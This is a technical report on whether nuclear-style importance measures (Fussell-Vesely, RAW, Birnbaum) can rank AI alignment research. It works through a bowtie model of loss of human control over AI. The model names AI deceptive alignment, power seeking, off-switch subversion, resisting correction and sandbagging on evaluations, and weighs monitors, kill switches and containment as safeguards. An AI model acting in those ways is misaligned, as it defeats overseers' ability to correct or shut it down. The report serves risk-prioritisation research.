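# Limits of Fussell-Vesely Importance and Risk Achievement Worth for Ranking Alignment Research

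## What is being ranked, and in what kind of risk model?

Safety engineers use Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth to rank the parts of a system, such as a nuclear plant or a spacecraft, by how much each part matters to the chance of an accident. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of total risk that involves the failure of a given part. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which total risk would rise if that part were certain to fail. Both need a risk model, which is a diagram of how harm could occur, with a probability attached to each step. The measures then take very little computation, and a plant operator can use the ranking to decide what to inspect first.

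Researchers have also begun to build risk models of advanced artificial intelligence, and some of these models include the safeguards that AI safety research is trying to improve. Using FV and RAW to rank that research would be convenient, but it may be harder than using them to rank pumps and valves.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on noticing when they do not. This is difficult partly because developers create large AI models by fitting billions or trillions of variables to data, rather than writing their behaviour by hand. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves developers without a first-principles blueprint of the system's internal logic. Interpretability research tries to recover some of that logic from the finished system.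 Corrigibility research looks for ways to train systems to let people correct them or shut them down. Other researchers assume that a system may be misaligned and work on ways to monitor it and intervene.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers a wider range of research. It collects the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, on topics from specifying what a system is for, to verifying that it works as specified, to preparing society for failures that happen anyway. Its priorities on loss of control include evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test and may understate its harmful capabilities. Casper and Mindermann hope the document will inform research funding, but a funder with a fixed budget needs more than a list of priorities, because money spent on one cannot go to another.

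Risk reduction is an obvious basis for that choice. If a funder could express each direction's effect as a reduction in the probability of a single harm, it could compare projects with little in common, and dividing by cost would give roughly the risk removed per dollar. A ranking by risk leaves out other reasons a funder may have to back a project, such as training new researchers.

### Fault trees, event trees and cut sets

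The models behind FV and RAW come from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

A fault tree starts from the harm, the top event, and works backwards. Below the top event the analyst writes the failures that could produce it, then the causes of those failures, and stops at basic events, the elementary failures simple enough to receive a probability directly. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if every input below it occurs, while an OR gate needs just one. For independent inputs with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the AND gate multiplies them:

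P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The OR gate gives the chance that at least one occurs:

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, a company runs an AI agent that might try to copy confidential files to an outside server. An automated monitor should flag the attempt, and an employee should then cut the connection. The files get out if the agent tries AND (the monitor misses the attempt OR the employee fails to act). Suppose these three basic events have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24, and the AND gate gives the probability that the files get out, 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024.

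An event tree models the same scenario in the other direction. It starts with an initiating event, here the attempt, and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. The files are gone if the monitor misses the attempt (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), or if the monitor flags it but the employee does nothing (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.004). The two probabilities again add up to 0.024.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) gives the simplest case, a system that fails only when a primary component and its spare fail at the same time, so its one minimal cut set has two members. The file-copying example has two minimal cut sets: the attempt together with a missed alarm (probability 0.02), and the attempt together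 with an idle employee (0.005). All three failures together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one. Adding the probabilities of the two minimal sets gives 0.025, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the case where all three failures occur (0.001). Analysts usually tolerate that error when the probabilities are small. Touzet and colleagues describe minimal cut sets as a guide to priorities in their own right, since they show the most direct routes to failure.

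A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree at a central event, with a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one, without probabilities, for a human losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Red teaming (testing by people who try to provoke failures), limits on computing power and interpretability tools are on the left as preventive barriers, and coordinated international shutdown is on the right.

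### The bowtie model

A preprint posted in June 2026, the bowtie model for short, supplies the probabilities. Its top event is loss of human control over advanced AI with "autonomous strategic agency", at any time up to 2070. Six threats could lead there:

- **Recursive self-improvement:** AI systems improve themselves until their capabilities escalate beyond control.
- **Power seeking:** a system accumulates resources and influence.
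- **Deceptive alignment:** a system behaves well under observation while holding other goals.
- **Loss of corrigibility:** a system's values lock in, so that people can no longer correct them.
- **Off-switch subversion:** a system defeats the mechanisms for shutting it down.
- **Malicious misuse:** people turn an aligned system into a weapon.

Each threat path has two or three safeguards, and each safeguard has a probability q of failing when needed. A threat leads to loss of control only if it arises and every safeguard on its path fails (AND logic), so the modellers multiply the values along each path and then add the six results. Each path is one minimal cut set. The table gives the point values. The last column is not in the preprint and was calculated from those values for this report.

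| Threat | Base probability | Safeguards on the path, with failure probability q | Path probability (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment controls 0.60; compute and model scaling controls 0.40; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.0162 |
| Power seeking | 0.18 | Red-team testing and safety audits 0.50; international governance frameworks 0.55; compute and model scaling controls 0.40 | 0.0198 |
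| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.60; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.0270 |
| Loss of corrigibility | 0.12 | Value update and oversight protocols 0.55; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.0149 |
| Off-switch subversion | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; redundant kill switches 0.60; compute and model scaling controls 0.40 | 0.0218 |
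| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control and licensing 0.45; international governance frameworks 0.55 | 0.0248 |
| **Total** | | | **0.1244** |

The total is 12.4%. The preprint's headline figure is a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every input at random from a range, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each input has a low, a most likely and a high value, and the table uses the most likely ones. The simulation gives a slightly higher figure because, for four of the six threats, the range extends further above the most likely value than below it (deceptive alignment runs from 0.15 to 0.30 around 0.20), which raises the average draw above the point value. Using the mean of each range in the same arithmetic gives 12.9%, also calculated for this report. The point values are therefore a fair substitute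 for the full simulation when comparing safeguards.

The table has 17 safeguard entries but only 11 different safeguards. Scalable alignment techniques and compute controls each appear on three paths, and interpretability and governance each appear on two. An analyst can treat scalable alignment as one safeguard or as three without changing the 12.4%, but the choice will greatly change any ranking.

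The arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that safeguards fail independently of one another. This is hard to accept for the alignment paths, since a system able to fool interpretability tools could probably fake its way through corrigibility training as well. Safeguards cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable of them fails, which puts a ceiling on each path's probability. For the deceptive alignment path, the ceiling is 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09, against 0.027 in the table. If every path were at its ceiling, the total would be about 38% instead of 12.4% (own calculation). The true figure presumably lies somewhere between. The modellers acknowledge that assuming independence may lead them to underestimate correlated failures.

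The second assumption is that the six threats are mutually exclusive, with negligible overlap. This looks unrealistic too, because a deceptively aligned system could well seek power. The base probabilities add up to 0.89, which leaves an 11% chance that none of the threats arises by 2070, but the upper ends of their ranges add up to 1.28, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. The assumption has little effect on the total, though. Treating the six paths as independent and combining them with the OR formula gives 11.8% (own calculation).

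The inputs are a weaker point than either assumption. The modellers took them from books, papers, expert surveys and online discussion. For 11 of the 17 safeguard entries, they acknowledge in their notes that they had "no direct quote" for the figure or range and inferred it. The 0.60 for containment controls rests partly on informal role-playing experiments in which one person, playing an AI, tried to talk another into letting it out. Entries without that phrase can also be poorly supported. For scalable alignment techniques, the modellers cite a 40% probability that alignment is much harder than misalignment, a one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI, and a median expert estimate of 10% for doom from misalignment. None of these is the probability that an alignment technique fails when needed.

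The model is also somewhat circular, because several inputs derive from experts' estimates of overall catastrophe. The base probability for power seeking, for instance, starts from a surveyed 5% risk of extinction. The modellers report that their total agrees with expert estimates, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because of that overlap. The narrow interval also calls for caution. The program draws 23 inputs independently and adds six paths, so low draws tend to cancel high ones and the spread shrinks even if the inputs are poorly known. One expert survey the modellers cite has a range of 10% to 80% for loss of control over superintelligent systems.

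The model can still serve as a running example. It is public, it includes every number needed for the calculation, and several of its safeguards have the same names as research directions that people fund.

### How far AI risk modelling has come

The idea of drawing fault trees for AI is about ten years old. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used one to show how a superintelligent system might escape its safety measures. It combined the tree with influence diagrams, which have separate symbols for chance events and decisions, and used those diagrams to represent interventions to reduce risk.

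Numbers came later. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published two papers on method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the quantitative side of the field as "still in its infancy" and propose six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each one into parameters.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
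4. Pick measurable indicators, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how those indicators bear on each parameter.
6. Combine the estimates into a total.

They tested the method mainly on cyber attacks, which have historical rates to start from. Loss of control has none. One use they foresee is finding the bottleneck steps in a scenario so that defenders know where to put scarce resources, which is already close to what an importance measure does.

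After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argued in September 2026 that classical methods suit systems whose failure modes an analyst can list in advance, and that AI systems operating in open-ended settings do not fit that description. They found no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables that depend on one another) or some other form suits a given AI risk. Most existing models are static and leave out how attackers and defenders adapt. Most also treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call rarely justified. Without that assumption, an analyst has to consider every pair of parameters that might be correlated. Ten parameters have 45 such pairs, and the 23 inputs on the preventive side of the bowtie model have 253 (own calculation). Analysts also have no record of catastrophes against which to check a model of one.

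Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about ranking interventions than about estimating total damage. Two models may disagree widely about expected damage and still put the same interventions in the same order, which they regard as a positive signal. Deciding which mitigation comes first may need only rough or directional estimates, whereas setting a safety threshold may call for a conservative upper bound. This is probably the strongest argument for computing importance measures on a model as uncertain as the bowtie model, but it depends on having several models to compare, and there are very few for loss of control.

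*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) rejects event trees and bow-ties for analysing loss of control because they trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. Hazards can also come from interactions between parts that each work as intended, and a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable triggering event. If this is right, a ranking of safeguards based on such diagrams would miss part of the risk even if the probabilities were accurate.

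No published AI risk model seems to report FV or RAW, although a limited search could have missed one. The nearest case is *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026), which describes a pipeline built at a hackathon. Language models extract chains of cause and effect from a policy document on biological threats, merge the duplicates and supply the probabilities. The pipeline then ranks the events in the merged diagram in three ways. One is Birnbaum importance, which is related to FV and RAW and compares expected harm with an event switched on and switched off. Another estimates how much a decision-maker would gain from learning an event's true probability. Marx calls the work a proof of concept and advises against basing decisions on its rankings.

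*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) measures the effectiveness of controls on an AI agent by dividing the probability of catastrophe under a baseline policy by the probability with the controls in force. If the baseline is the same system without one control, this ratio is RAW for a single failure path, though the paper does not use that name. In its example of a warehouse robot under attack, the ratio is 1.53, so the controls reduce the chance of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second from about 77% to 51% (the 77% is calculated here from the ratio and the 51%).

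A third near miss is *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), which computes Birnbaum importance and risk reduction worth, another standard ratio, for a model involving road traffic, using both a fault tree and a causal network. For one event, a blocked view, the Birnbaum values differ significantly between the two because the fault tree omits the confounding effect of traffic density. The importance of a part can depend on the form of the model as well as on the probabilities in it.

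FV and RAW could rank the 11 safeguards of the bowtie model because each one is on one or more threat paths and has a failure probability that an analyst can set to zero or one to see how the total changes. A research direction is an action that may change the model itself. A year of interpretability funding might lower the 0.50 on the deceptive alignment path to 0.40. It might also improve corrigibility training, or show that the 0.50 should have been 0.80. Research on provably safe AI architectures, which Touzet and colleagues consider urgent, corresponds to no entry in the table, so neither measure can rank it.

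## What do the standard importance measures say, and why do they disagree?

FV and RAW rank the bowtie model's 11 safeguards differently. Scalable alignment techniques come first by FV, and compute controls come first by RAW. Both measures combine the same few quantities, so we can find exactly where the disagreement comes from.

### Where the measures come from

Birnbaum importance, B, is the oldest of the standard measures, proposed by Z. W. Birnbaum in 1969. It is the change in total risk R per unit change in one safeguard's failure probability q, with everything else held fixed. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides *Importance of Basic Events* show that this equals the risk if the safeguard were certain to fail minus the risk if it were certain to work. B is also the probability that the safeguard is critical, meaning that other failures have left the outcome dependent on it alone. In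 the bowtie model, containment controls are critical when recursive self-improvement begins and both compute controls and alignment techniques fail, so their B is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.027.

B does not depend on how often the safeguard itself fails, so a pump that almost never breaks can have the same B as one that breaks every month. Haugen and Rausand regard this as a possible weakness.

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), which Jerry Fussell and William Vesely developed in the 1970s, takes a failure's probability into account. Strictly, it is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing that failure has occurred, given that the top event has occurred.

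RAW and risk reduction worth (RRW) come from work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) set out to evaluate how much a reactor's containment and safety functions matter. They defined RRW to measure a feature's importance in reducing risk further, and RAW to measure its importance in keeping risk at its present level. RRW is the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the feature never failed. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) had already examined how existing reliability measures relate to one another and to values from game theory, in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*.

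### The algebra

In a model like the bowtie model, total risk is a linear function of any one failure probability. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, two analysts at the Finnish nuclear regulator, start from this fact. Some of the risk is on paths that include the safeguard, and this part is proportional to q. The rest, C, is on other paths:

R = Bq + C

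If the safeguard never fails, q is 0 and only C remains. If it always fails, q is 1 and the risk is B + C. The other three measures follow:

FV = Bq / R

RAW = (B + C) / R = 1 + B(1 − q) / R

RRW = R / C = 1 / (1 − FV)

Interpretability and monitoring, for example, is on the paths for deceptive alignment and loss of corrigibility, which together contribute 0.0419 to the total of 0.1244. Dividing 0.0419 by the 0.50 probability that interpretability and monitoring fails gives a B of 0.084. Its FV is 0.0419 / 0.1244 = 0.34, its RAW is 1 + 0.084 × 0.50 / 0.1244 = 1.34, and its RRW is 1 / (1 − 0.34) = 1.51.

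Substituting FV into the expression for RAW gives a direct link between the two:

RAW = 1 + FV(1/q − 1)

FV cannot exceed 1, so RAW cannot exceed 1/q. If a safeguard already fails half the time, making it fail every time can at most double the risk. This limit hardly matters in a nuclear plant, where a valve with a failure probability of 0.0001 could in principle have a RAW of 10,000. But in the bowtie model, even the most reliable safeguard fails 40% of the time, so no RAW can exceed 2.5.

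The formula FV = Bq/R is not always exact. Bq/R is the share of the risk that would disappear if the safeguard were perfect, whereas FV as originally defined is the share in which the safeguard's failure is part of some complete cut set. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, explain the difference with a system that fails when any two of its three components fail. In an example with invented numbers, three monitors watch an AI agent, each independently fails half the time, and the system fails whenever two or more do. The system fails with probability 0.5. The first monitor's failure belongs to a complete cut set in 75% of those cases, but making that monitor perfect would remove only 50% of the risk, because the system would still fail whenever the other two did.

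Bäckström and colleagues call the second figure the fractional contribution and recommend it for setting priorities. The two figures are equal if no two cut sets can occur together, or if the analyst ignores that possibility and adds up the cut sets. The bowtie modellers treat their threats as mutually exclusive, so the formula is exact for their model. If the threats can overlap, the formula is an approximation, and probably a worse one than in nuclear work because the failure probabilities are much higher.

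### Values for the bowtie model

The table lists all four measures for the 11 safeguards, ordered by FV. We calculated them from the preprint's point values, treating a safeguard that appears on several paths as one event.

| Safeguard | q | Paths | B | FV | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable alignment techniques | 0.45 | 3 | 0.129 | 0.466 | 1.57 | 1.87 |
| Compute and model scaling controls | 0.40 | 3 | 0.145 | 0.465 | 1.70 | 1.87 |
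| International governance frameworks | 0.55 | 2 | 0.081 | 0.358 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 0.50 | 2 | 0.084 | 0.336 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| Corrigibility training | 0.60 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.217 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| Access control and licensing | 0.45 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.199 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Hardware failsafe | 0.65 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.176 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| Redundant kill switches | 0.60 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.176 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
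| Red-team testing and safety audits | 0.50 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.159 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Containment controls | 0.60 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.130 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Value update and oversight protocols | 0.55 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.119 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The FV column adds up to far more than 1. Every path needs two or three failures, so the same risk counts towards two or three safeguards.

The four safeguards that appear on more than one path rank highest by every measure, but this depends on treating each as a single event. If all 17 entries in the model were treated as separate safeguards, the 0.466 for scalable alignment would split into 0.217, 0.130 and 0.119, and corrigibility training would tie for first with two other entries on the deceptive alignment path. Treating scalable alignment as one event seems better for research, since a technique that works against deceptive alignment would probably also help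 against loss of corrigibility, but the model does not show how much of the benefit carries over.

### Why FV and RAW reverse the order

FV and RAW rank eight of the 55 pairs of safeguards in opposite orders. These pairs include the top two safeguards (scalable alignment and compute controls) and the next two (governance and interpretability).

FV depends on Bq, the risk that gets past a safeguard now. RAW depends on B(1 − q), the extra risk that would get past if the safeguard stopped working. Scalable alignment and compute controls each let through about 0.058, but compute controls fail less often, so they hold back more (0.087 against 0.071) and have a higher RAW. In the other pair, governance lets through slightly more than interpretability does (0.045 against 0.042) and holds back less (0.036 against 0.042). In general, (RAW − 1)/FV equals (1 − q)/q, so if two safeguards have the same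 FV, the more reliable one always has the higher RAW.

Specialists have disagreed about whether the two measures are related. In 1998 Michael Cheok, Gareth Parry and Richard Sherry published a paper on the use of importance measures in regulation. Vesely replied with "supplemental viewpoints", and Cheok, Parry and Sherry answered him in *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (1998). According to Laitonen and Niemelä, the participants held that FV and RAW have no functional or direct relation. This is right in the sense that FV alone does not determine RAW. The hardware failsafe and the redundant kill switches, for example, have the same FV but different RAWs. But if the failure probability q is known, either measure determines the other, whatever the structure of the system, so an analyst who has q and FV learns nothing new from RAW.

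Vesely worried that criteria based on FV could miss important contributors to risk and even lead to unsafe conclusions.

### What each measure is good for

Vesely and colleagues intended RRW for choosing improvements and RAW for choosing what to maintain and keep reliable. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) applied both to a set of reactor risk assessments and found that the systems, components and human actions that matter for reducing risk are not necessarily the ones that matter for controlling it. The values varied by orders of magnitude within a single plant. In the bowtie model, RAW ranges only from 1.09 to 1.70, largely because of the ceiling.

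RAW would be the right measure for a government considering dropping its export controls on AI chips. If compute controls failed completely, the total risk in the model would rise from 12.4% to 21.1%, a bigger increase than for any other safeguard. RAW is less useful for choosing research because its maximum possible value is lowest for the least reliable safeguards, which may well be the ones that most need work. The hardware failsafe has a failure probability of 0.65, so its RAW could not exceed 1.54 even if every threat path ran through it.

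FV and RRW measure the room for improvement. Perfect alignment techniques would cut the total from 12.4% to 6.6%. The two measures always give the same ranking, because RRW rises whenever FV does.

B is useful for comparing small improvements of equal absolute size. Suppose one project could lower the failure probability of compute controls by 0.05, and another could do the same for scalable alignment. The first would remove more risk, 0.0072 compared with 0.0065. If each project instead removed a tenth of the present failure probability, FV would be the right measure to use, and the scalable alignment project would remove slightly more risk, 0.00581 compared with 0.00578. Differential importance, a later measure, requires the analyst to choose explicitly between these two assumptions.

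That margin is too small to rely on. Changing the failure probability of scalable alignment from 0.45 to 0.44 is enough to put compute controls first by FV as well, and the modellers' own range for that probability is 0.35 to 0.55. The RAW ranking is more robust, since the probability would have to fall to about 0.36 to reverse it (own calculation).

The modellers ran a sensitivity analysis by moving groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges. Among the safeguards, scalable alignment had the largest effect, at about 10.5% of the total risk in either direction. Governance and the shutdown mechanisms had an effect of 5–6%, and access control about 4%. Every preventive safeguard has a range of 0.10 on either side of its point value, so for single safeguards this test gives nearly the same ranking as B.

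The preprint's conclusion singles out scalable alignment and governance as barriers to strengthen, but the modellers did not test compute controls or interpretability. By the same arithmetic, compute controls would change the total by 11.6%, against 10.4% for scalable alignment, and interpretability would score slightly higher than governance (own calculation).

*Aggregation of Importance Measures for decision making in reliability engineering*, by Compare, Bellora and Zio, combines conflicting rankings with methods from the theory of elections, treating each measure as a voter and each component as a candidate. It groups Birnbaum and RRW for design decisions, and FV, RAW and criticality importance (another name for Bq/R) for testing and maintenance.

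FV, RRW and criticality importance are separate measures, but they give identical rankings whenever FV equals Bq/R. In the bowtie model, three of the five measures rank scalable alignment above compute controls, but they are these same three, so their agreement should count only once. A funder would do better to decide whether the question is about improving a safeguard or preserving one, and then use the measure that fits.

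### Shares can rise when nothing has changed

FV, RAW and RRW all compare a safeguard with the present total risk, so they can change even when the safeguard does not. Laitonen and Niemelä illustrate this with a water line that has a pipe, one pump and one valve. The line's failure probability is about 0.01, nearly all of it due to the pump. The pipe has a failure probability of only 0.00001 and an FV of about 0.001. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel reduces the line's failure probability to about 0.00002. The pipe is as reliable as before, but its FV rises to 0.47 and its RAW rises from 99 to about 47,000, while its B stays at 1.

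The same thing would happen in the bowtie model. If research halved the failure probability of scalable alignment, total risk would fall to 9.5%, and the FV of international governance would rise from 0.36 to 0.47 (own calculation). Governance shares no path with scalable alignment, so improving governance would remove as much risk as before. A funder who compared this year's FV with last year's might conclude that governance had become more urgent.

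Laitonen and Niemelä recommend plotting B against q instead. Both are absolute quantities, and a safeguard's own q does not affect its B. Their product is the risk that making the safeguard perfect would remove, so the plot also shows what a funder would want from FV.

### When every step scores the same

FV gives the same score to safeguards that appear on the same path and no other. The hardware failsafe and the kill switches tie in the table because both appear only on the off-switch path. If the whole model is one path, all of its safeguards get the same score.

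*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an argument of this form. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The arithmetic is the same as for safeguards, with "the premise is true" in place of "the safeguard fails". The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Premise | Probability | FV | RAW |
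|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 0.40 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 |
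| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 1 | 2.50 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

The premises' probabilities multiply to about 5%. (In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) Every premise has an FV of 1 and an infinite RRW, because the catastrophe in this argument requires all of them. RAW differs between premises, but only because their probabilities differ, since on a single path it is exactly 1/q, where q is the premise's probability. The two premises that Carlsmith thinks least likely therefore have the highest RAW.

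RAW also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Carlsmith gives a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, to guard against biases from multiplying many premises. The product is again about 5%, but the last premise, which covers everything from deployment to catastrophe, now has a RAW of 5.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. If those scenarios required none of the premises, each FV would fall to between 0.72 and 0.84 (own calculation), and all six would still tie. FV can distinguish between steps only if the model has several paths with different steps on them, and the modeller partly decides how many paths there are.

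### The thresholds, and the committee that questioned them

Nuclear operators usually sort components into categories of importance instead of using the full ranking. In December 1999 the NRC asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to evaluate the measures they use for this. The committee replied the following February in a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), which gives an example of the thresholds then in use. A component counted as highly significant if it met any of these conditions:

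- FV above 0.005 and RAW above 2
- FV above 0.1
- RAW above 100

Every preventive safeguard in the bowtie model meets the second condition, since the lowest FV is 0.119. None meets the first, because no RAW reaches 2, and the ceiling of 2.5 rules out the third. The thresholds therefore put all 11 safeguards in the top category and don't help a funder choose between them.

The main reason is that the model is small. With only six paths, the average path accounts for a sixth of the risk, so anything on an average path exceeds the 0.1 threshold. In a finer model, an analyst could split the off-switch path into two equal halves, each with its own hardware failsafe. Each failsafe would then have an FV of 0.088, below the threshold, although the total risk would be the same. ACRS's transcript (2000) of the meeting before the letter shows that the committee knew about this kind of effect. Its chairman,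 Dana Powers, remarked that some reactor studies have many small contributors to risk and others a few dominant ones, and that sometimes this is because one team has broken down the same accidents more finely.

ACRS listed thresholds as one of three limitations. Operators used different thresholds, some gave more weight to RAW than to FV, and nobody knew how these choices related to the actual frequency of accidents. The committee also pointed out that importance measures usually apply to individual components, while a decision may affect a group of components that matters more than any one of them.

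The remaining limitation concerned the scope and quality of the risk assessment. A study that treats fires or human performance incompletely will distort the importance of everything else. The bowtie model's rankings also depend on which threats it includes. Malicious misuse is arguably the threat that fits the model least well, because an aligned system that someone uses as a weapon may still be under that person's control. Removing this path would drop governance from third place by FV to a tie for seventh and raise the FV of scalable alignment from 0.47 to 0.58 (own calculation). Conservative estimates can also distort importance. Gary Holahan of the NRC staff told the committee that a sequence of events may look dominant partly because of the conservative assumptions in it.

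The committee thought it best to make decisions by calculating how each option would change the frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactive material. It defended importance measures for cases where this is difficult. Its example was "special treatment", the additional requirements for safety-related equipment. Operators first sort components by importance and then decide which requirements each category needs, without quantifying their effect on risk. Even then, a panel of experts makes the final decision and considers other information about the plant. Instead of importance measures, some operators used Top Event Prevention Analysis, which works from the combinations of components that would be enough to prevent an accident.

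George Apostolakis, the committee's vice chairman, was uncomfortable with leaving so much to the panel. He called it a "disturbing trend" to answer every flaw in an analytical tool by saying that the experts would take care of it. He accepted that a tool could be approximate, but it had to be sound. Holahan replied that a regulator has to make decisions with the models it has, and that waiting for better ones could take years. Holahan's side seems to have prevailed. *Development of Risk Importance Measures for Dynamic PRA Based on Risk Triplet* (Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues, 2024) still says that the traditional measures have proved practicable in nuclear regulation.

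The committee's exception seems to fit alignment research only in part. Hardly anyone can calculate what a year of interpretability funding would do to the probability of losing control, just as reactor analysts cannot easily quantify the effect of an additional requirement. But reactor analysts can check at least the more frequent failures in their models against decades of operating experience. In the bowtie model, the failure probabilities that the research is supposed to improve are also largely unknown.

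## What if research changes a safeguard by a large or unknown amount?

Birnbaum importance, B, is accurate for a change of any size to a single safeguard in a model like the bowtie model. This matters because alignment research aims at large changes, and B is a derivative. Risk analysts call such measures local because in most models a derivative describes only small changes around the present values. B does not include the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance and which may differ greatly from one research direction to another.

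### One safeguard, any size of change

The formula R = Bq + C describes a straight line. As long as the other failure probabilities stay fixed, this equation therefore holds exactly whether q falls by 0.01 or by 0.40:

change in risk = B × change in q

Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, show that risk models of this general type are multilinear, meaning linear in each input separately. Their test case is a model developed for NASA's lunar programme. The extra terms in their equations are products of changes in two or more probabilities, so they are zero when only one probability changes.

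Suppose a breakthrough lowers the failure probability of interpretability from 0.50 to 0.10, while other research lowers that of scalable alignment techniques from 0.45 to 0.35. The breakthrough removes 0.0837 × 0.40, or about 3.3 percentage points of the 12.4% total. The alignment work removes 0.129 × 0.10, or 1.3 points. Yet scalable alignment has both the higher FV (0.47 against 0.34) and the higher B. The rankings fail here because they don't account for the size of each reduction in failure probability (0.40 and 0.10).

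Interpretability ranks above scalable alignment if research reduces its failure probability by more than about 1.5 times as much. Across all 11 safeguards, the highest B is 5.4 times the lowest, so if research reduces one safeguard's failure probability by more than 5.4 times as much as another's, the first ranks higher whatever their B values (own calculations).

FV still gives an upper bound on how much risk a project can remove by improving one safeguard, because a failure probability cannot fall below zero. Perfect containment controls would remove 1.6 points of risk, while lowering the failure probability of interpretability by 0.20 would remove 1.7 points. A funder who is confident that interpretability research would achieve at least that reduction can rank it above research on containment controls without knowing how well that research would go.

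Research that greatly improves a safeguard also changes FV and RAW. Laitonen and Niemelä give an example in which a backup pump becomes ten times more reliable. Its FV falls from about 0.83 to 0.33, but its RAW rises from about 800 to 3,300 (calculated here from their failure probabilities). With thresholds of 0.1 for FV and 1,000 for RAW, the improvement moves the pump from the medium-risk to the high-risk category.

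The same would happen to scalable alignment if research halved its failure probability. It would fall from first to third by FV and rise from second to first by RAW, while its B stayed at 0.129 (own calculation). The higher RAW is a reason to maintain the safeguard, but not a reason to fund more of the same research.

### When one parameter sets two safeguards

Risk is a straight-line function of a safeguard's failure probability as long as that probability appears only once on any path. Scalable alignment is on three paths in the bowtie model, but only once on each, so risk is still linear in its failure probability. If two safeguards on the same path share a parameter, risk is no longer linear in that parameter.

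In an invented example, a threat has a probability of 0.20 and a developer guards against it with two monitors of the same design. The monitors fail independently, but each has failure probability q, and research that improves the design improves both. The path's probability is then 0.20 × q², which is 0.05 when q is 0.50. Halving q reduces it to 0.0125, a cut of 75%. The derivative with respect to q at the starting point is 2 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.20. Multiplying this by the 0.25 fall in q gives 0.05, so an analyst who relied on the derivative would predict a cut of 100%.

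In general, lowering q by a fraction f removes 2f − f² of the path's risk, whereas the derivative predicts 2f. For a 10% improvement the two figures are 19% and 20%, which is close enough for most purposes. For an 80% improvement, like the interpretability breakthrough above, they are 96% and 160%.

The two monitors can share the parameter q without failing together. If a single flaw always disabled both, their failures would be one event and the path would contain q only once. Risk would again be linear in q, but the path's probability would be 0.10 instead of 0.05.

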